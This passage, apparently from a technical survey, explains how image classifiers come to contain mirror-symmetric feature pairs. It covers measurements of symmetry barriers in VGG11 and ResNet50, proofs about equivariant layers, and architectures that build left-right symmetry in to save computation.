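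Olah and colleagues regard this as a successful prediction and as some protection against fooling themselves. The evidence is that training filled these families with features similar to those in InceptionV1, when it could have filled them with others. The rotated copies alone are not evidence, because the design guarantees them. Olah and colleagues judged the similarity by inspection, and because the network's accuracy is low, it is uncertain how far the result would hold for a network that classifies well.

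The experiment tested rotation, not reflection, so it does not directly support the mirrored pairs. A comparable experiment would force half the units into left-right pairs and check whether they included detectors for snouts, S-curves and humans beside animals. Researchers later built mirror symmetry into image classifiers.

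## Measuring and explaining mirror pairing, 2023 to 2026

Bökman and Kahl replaced inspection by eye with a test that covers every channel of a convolutional network at once. They ran it on image classifiers other than InceptionV1.

### Averaging a network with its mirror image

Bökman and Kahl first copy the network and flip every kernel in the copy left to right. The copy treats a mirrored photograph as the original treats the photograph itself. They then reorder the copy's channels to line up with the original's, by comparing how the channels in each layer respond to the training images and choosing the best overall match. Finally, they average the two sets of weights and test the result. If A₁ and A₂ are the accuracies of the original and the flipped copy, and A is the accuracy of the averaged network, then

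GCNN barrier = (½(A₁ + A₂) − A) / ½(A₁ + A₂)

A group equivariant CNN (GCNN) is a convolutional network with weights tied so that every layer is exactly equivariant. Reordering its flipped copy makes it identical to the original, so averaging the two changes nothing and the barrier is zero.

Suppose a layer has the kernels (2, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1), which are nearly mirror images. Flipping them gives (−1, 0, 2) and (1, 0, −1), and the best reordering swaps these two. Averaging the result with the originals gives (1.5, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1.5), an exact mirrored pair. Averaging makes a whole network symmetric in the same way, if applying the reordering twice restores the original order. The barrier is therefore the accuracy lost by making the network exactly symmetric. If the kernels had no mirrored partners, averaging would blend unrelated kernels and the network would lose a lot of accuracy.

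Averaging imperfectly matched channels also makes their responses less variable, which by itself hurts accuracy. Bökman and Kahl correct for this by rescaling each channel, a step known as REPAIR.

They trained VGG11, an eleven-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The table gives averages over 18 to 24 networks of each kind. The invariance error is the difference between a network's outputs for a photograph and for its mirror image, relative to the size of those outputs.

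| VGG11 on CIFAR10 | Accuracy | Invariance error | GCNN barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mirrored training images | 87.9% | 0.41 | 0.050 |
| Mirrored training images | 90.1% | 0.28 | 0.040 |
| Same, with a late invariance loss | 90.2% | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| Same, with an invariance loss throughout | 89.2% | 0.063 | 0.0019 |
| GCNN | 89.9% | about 0 | 0.0009 |

The invariance loss penalises a network for giving different outputs for a photograph and its mirror image. The hidden layers end up almost as symmetric as those of a GCNN, even though the loss doesn't constrain them directly. In one of these networks, each of the 64 filters in the first layer is either nearly symmetric or closely matches the mirror image of another filter. When a network is trained on mirrored images without the loss, the paired filters match less closely.

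Bökman and Kahl also averaged pairs of separately trained networks. The barrier was 0.037 for two networks trained with the invariance loss, about twenty times the barrier between one such network and its own mirror image. For two networks trained with mirrored images but without the invariance loss, it was 0.051, not much above the 0.040 between one such network and its mirror image. The barrier between the network trained without mirrored images and its flipped copy was 0.050, so the copy matches it hardly better than a different network would. This matters for InceptionV1 because Szegedy and colleagues don't list mirroring among its training variations. However, VGG11 trained on tiny pictures may be a poor guide to InceptionV1.

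The results for ResNet50, a deeper network, are closer to the original InceptionV1 case because they use ImageNet. Bökman and Kahl tested networks trained with two standard recipes from the Torchvision library, and four self-supervised networks. The self-supervised networks learned from unlabelled photographs by being trained to produce matching outputs for altered versions of the same photograph, including mirrored ones.

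| ResNet50 on ImageNet | Accuracy | Accuracy after averaging | GCNN barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Torchvision recipe | 76.1% | 72.5% | 0.038 |
| Newer Torchvision recipe | 80.3% | 75.9% | 0.055 |
| Older recipe with invariance loss | 75.4% | 74.5% | 0.005 |
| MoCo-v3 (self-supervised) | 74.6% | 68.1% | 0.081 |
| BYOL (self-supervised) | 70.4% | 62.4% | 0.118 |
| SimSiam (self-supervised) | 68.3% | 59.3% | 0.121 |
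| DINO (self-supervised) | 75.3% | 62.4% | 0.166 |

The two standard networks lose 2.9 and 4.4 percentage points, compared with 20 points in earlier work that merged two separately trained ResNet50s. This is good evidence that ordinary ImageNet classifiers are fairly close to mirror-symmetric throughout.

Three of the four self-supervised networks have lower invariance errors than either standard network, but all four have higher barriers. Bökman and Kahl call this curious and do not explain it. Whatever the reason, nearly invariant outputs are not enough to infer that the layers consist of mirrored pairs and symmetric units.

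Part of the remaining asymmetry comes from the image size. A layer that moves two positions at a time across an even width starts at the left edge but stops short of the right one, so it treats an image and its mirror image slightly differently. ResNet50 usually takes images 224 pixels wide, so the width is even each of the five times the network halves it. When Bökman and Kahl used 225 pixels with the invariance loss, the barrier fell from 0.005 to 0.00007. Without that loss, the barrier was higher at 225 pixels (0.056) than at 224 (0.038), so small differences between the standard networks probably don't mean much.

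### Why pairs might form

Bökman and Kahl's explanation starts from a 2022 conjecture by Entezari and colleagues. The conjecture is that if two networks of the same design learn from the same data, the units of one can usually be reordered so that the two networks can be averaged with almost no loss of accuracy.

If every training photograph is as likely to appear mirrored as not, any training run is just as likely as a second run that starts with the same kernels flipped and sees the mirrored version of each photograph in the same order. The second run produces an exact flipped copy of the first network. If the conjecture holds for these two networks, reordering the copy's channels nearly recovers the original, which is the mirrored-kernel rule. This argument does not depend on snouts or any other particular feature.

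The argument has two gaps. First, the conjecture is unproven, and the 20-point loss for separate ResNet50s suggests that it holds only loosely in practice, at least with the matching methods used. Second, applying the best reordering twice might not restore the original order, for example when several filters are nearly equal, and then the reordering would not sort the units into pairs.

The proof that a flip has to swap units in exactly equivariant ReLU layers is short. Let A be an invertible matrix acting on the totals before the ReLU, and B one acting on the activations after it, with

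ReLU(Ax) = B ReLU(x) for every x

If x is −1 in one position and 0 elsewhere, the right side is zero, so the corresponding column of A has no negative entries. Changing the −1 to +1 then shows that this column is the same in A and B. This holds for every position, so A = B. Suppose some row of A has two positive entries, a and b, and x has −b in the position that a multiplies, a in the position that b multiplies, and 0 elsewhere. On the left, the row gives −ab + ab = 0. On the right, the ReLU removes the −b first, which leaves ab. The two sides differ, so each row can have only one positive entry, and each unit takes over the response of exactly one unit, possibly rescaled.

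The rescaling allows slightly looser pairs than a plain swap does. For example, a right unit could always respond twice as strongly as its left partner if its outgoing weights were half as large. Bökman and Kahl searched only for plain swaps, so their barriers may overstate the asymmetry.

The proof assumes that the layers are equivariant, but a network does not need equivariant layers if every picture shows the important features in both orientations. Bökman and Kahl give the example of a very small network, with one filter, a ReLU and an average over positions, that must classify such pictures by which of two shapes they contain. An equivariant network of the same size would need a symmetric filter, which does worse on this task than a filter for one of the shapes in one orientation.

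They suggest that textures might create such cases in real photographs. Elephant skin usually shows the same pattern in several orientations at once, so a network with limited capacity might do better to detect more textures than to detect each one in every orientation. But a photograph of one dog usually shows its snout pointing in only one direction. If this reasoning is right, mirrored pairs should be more common for heads and bodies than for textures. The barrier is a single figure for the whole network, so it cannot test this.

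### When the layers must be equivariant

*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves that an equivariant network has equivariant layers if its parameters are identifiable. Roughly, parameters are identifiable if any other weights computing the same function differ from them only by a symmetry of the hidden layers, such as a reordering of the units.

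The idea is easiest to see in a fully connected classifier that gives the same output for every image and its mirror image. Mirroring all of its first-layer weights produces a network that treats each image as the original treated the mirrored image, so both networks compute the same function. If reordering units is the only symmetry, mirroring the first-layer weights must amount to reordering the first-layer units. Every unit is then either symmetric or has a mirrored twin, and the argument continues through the later layers. Identifiability also makes the reordering unique. Since mirroring twice changes nothing, applying the same reordering twice must also change nothing, which closes the second gap in the earlier argument.

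Units that contribute nothing to the output need separate treatment, because their weights can be anything. Shahverdi and colleagues show in a small example that setting such a unit's weights to zero restores the symmetry without changing the function.

Mathematicians have proved identifiability for several kinds of network, including fully connected ones that use the smooth function tanh, but not for deep ReLU networks. One obstacle is the identity

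ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

Two units with opposite weights can therefore pass a signal on as if there were no ReLU, so the layers can be equivariant without swapping units. InceptionV1 uses ReLU and is at best approximately invariant to flips, so the theorem is inconclusive for this network.

Shahverdi and colleagues illustrate both situations with small fully connected networks trained on CIFAR10 to classify pictures or reproduce them. They applied a loss for equivariance during the second half of training. With tanh, the first-layer filters are mostly symmetric or have a mirrored twin. Some twins also have the opposite sign, which tanh allows because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and both satisfy f(x) − f(−x) = x. With GELU, many filters have a negated copy facing the same way, especially in the network that reproduces pictures, as one would expect if the network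 were using this identity to bypass the nonlinearity. The evidence is visual, and the training explicitly encouraged symmetry, so it illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how often mirrored filters arise without that encouragement.

### Symmetric objects and pooling

In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024) investigated why learning would produce a pattern that neuroscientists had found in the macaque brain. Neurons in one region respond similarly to the left and right profiles of a face but differently to a frontal view.

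They rendered 225 three-dimensional objects in nine categories, each from nine angles between the left and right profiles. For every layer of AlexNet, they measured how much the responses to each pair of views differed, then correlated this table of differences with its mirror image. A high correlation means the layer distinguishes between views but treats mirrored views alike. For faces, chairs, airplanes, tools and animals, the correlation was below 0.1 throughout the convolutional layers and jumped above 0.6 in the first fully connected layer. Replacing that layer with an average over positions gave very similar values, so the jump does not require a special pattern of learned weights.

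The averaging works because it ignores position. If flipping a photograph only flips each channel's activation map, every channel has the same average before and after. Farzmahdi and colleagues found that AlexNet's maps come closer to this condition in deeper convolutional layers, more so for left-right flips than for upside-down flips or quarter turns. In an untrained AlexNet, the maps move further from this condition with depth.

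The equivariance measure flips each map but never exchanges channels, so a unit scores well only if it is its own mirror partner. Even a perfect mirrored pair would score badly. Averaging over positions would not make such a pair invariant to reflection, because a later unit would still have to combine the two averages, as in a union over cases.

To find out what kind of training matters, they trained four networks of the same design on different data:

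| Training data | Mirrored views of faces treated alike? |
|---|---|
| CIFAR10, whose ten categories are all roughly symmetric objects | Yes |
| Photographs of house-number digits | Hardly |
| Digits, half of them mirrored, with the same labels | Yes |
| The same pictures, with mirrored digits as ten extra categories | Hardly |

The last two networks were trained on identical images, so the labels caused the difference between them. The CIFAR10 network was trained without mirrored images, which suggests that ordinary photographs of symmetric objects can be enough to produce the effect. None of the networks needed face images as a category.

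The last row is compatible with mirrored pairs, because a network that has to distinguish a 7 from a mirrored 7 could use a pair of detectors to do so. Flipping the picture would swap the detectors' responses and then the two answers, so the network would be equivariant but not invariant. The experiment shows when networks learn to treat mirrored views alike, but not whether they have separate left and right units beforehand.

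*Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) offers a measure that would help here because it allows for swapped channels. The measure compares which images a layer represents as similar before and after a transformation. Swapping two channels leaves these similarities unchanged, so researchers do not have to specify the swap in advance. A perfect score is necessary for exact equivariance of this kind but does not prove it. The paper concentrates on quarter turns.

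### Reflections in InceptionV1

Only Gorton returned to InceptionV1 itself. Each feature in Gorton's group crosscoder includes a record of which mixed3b neurons should be active after the image is flipped. For a mirrored pair, the left feature's record should match the right feature's activations in the unflipped image, and vice versa.

Gorton's clusters agree with the families found by hand, which is evidence that the transformed copies in mixed3b are not just a product of selective inspection. But the comparison accepts any rotation or flip as a match, so the features in a family may be related by rotation alone, as arcs could be. Separating the matches that require a flip from those that a rotation can produce would give the missing count of mirrored pairs for mixed3b, though not for most of the dog-head circuit, which is in later layers.

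### Building the symmetry in

If networks learn mirror symmetry anyway, designers could build it in and save computation. Bökman, Nordström and Kahl (2025), in *Flopping for FLOPs*, do this for several modern image classifiers. ("Flopping" is another word for left-right mirroring, and FLOPs are floating-point operations.)

Take a mirrored pair with activations L and R that feeds another pair, and ignore position. The mirrored-kernel rule says that the left-to-left weight equals the right-to-right weight, p, and that both crossing weights equal q. The weights therefore form the matrix [[p, q], [q, p]], and the new totals are

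L′ = pL + qR

R′ = qL + pR

This takes four multiplications. Adding and subtracting the two lines gives

L′ + R′ = (p + q)(L + R)

L′ − R′ = (p − q)(L − R)

If a network stores sums and differences instead of left and right activations, it needs only two multiplications, by p + q and p − q. With p = 3, q = −1, L = 2 and R = 1, the direct calculation gives L′ = pL + qR = 5 and R′ = qL + pR = 1. Multiplying the sum, 3, by 2 and the difference, 1, by 4 gives 6 and 4, which are the sum and difference of 5 and 1. Inhibition between the left and right pathways, represented by a negative q, makes the network amplify the difference more than the sum.

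Flipping the image leaves the sum of a mirror pair's activations unchanged and reverses the sign of their difference. In a full layer, weights cannot mix sums with differences without breaking this pattern. A matrix with c inputs and d outputs, which normally takes cd multiplications, therefore splits into two blocks of (c/2)(d/2) each, for a total of cd/2. Because a ReLU does not preserve a change of sign, the network converts back to left and right activations for the nonlinear step, then returns to sums and differences. These conversions add little computation.

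Bökman and colleagues trained symmetric versions of ViT (a vision transformer), ConvNeXt (a convolutional network) and ResMLP (a simpler design) on ImageNet. Each has about half the parameters of its standard counterpart. Each cell in the table lists the standard version first.

| Model | Accuracy | Billion operations per image | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H | 84.6%, 84.4% | 168.0, 87.3 | 431, 501 |
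| ViT-L | 84.2%, 83.4% | 61.9, 32.2 | 1,064, 1,204 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 82.6%, 82.6% | 60.0, 30.3 | 1,284, 1,527 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 79.7%, 76.8% | 4.3, 2.3 | 9,649, 7,851 |
| ResMLP-L24 | 80.4%, 81.5% | 63.3, 31.7 | 1,107, 1,756 |
| ResMLP-S24 | 79.4%, 74.9% | 6.0, 3.1 | 6,445, 7,025 |

The largest models lose little or no accuracy, but the small ones lose several points. Speed increases less than the number of operations falls, because some steps run no faster. ViT-H processes only 16% more images per second, and the small ConvNeXt becomes slower. ResMLP-L24 appears to improve, but the standard version it is compared with did unexpectedly badly. Bökman and colleagues trained each model once and did not tune the settings for the symmetric versions. The smallest symmetric transformer failed to train.

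*Quick ViTs* (2025) applies the same idea to the eight combinations of flips and quarter turns that map a square onto itself.

The design gives every layer equal numbers of sums and differences, as if the layer consisted entirely of mirrored pairs. An equal split may not be ideal, because symmetric units would contribute only to the sums, which a flip leaves unchanged, and ordinary classifiers often learn more features of that kind. Strict symmetry may not be ideal at every depth either. A version of ViT-H with mirror symmetry in only the first half of its layers reached 85.0%, the best result in the study, with about three quarters of the standard model's operations.
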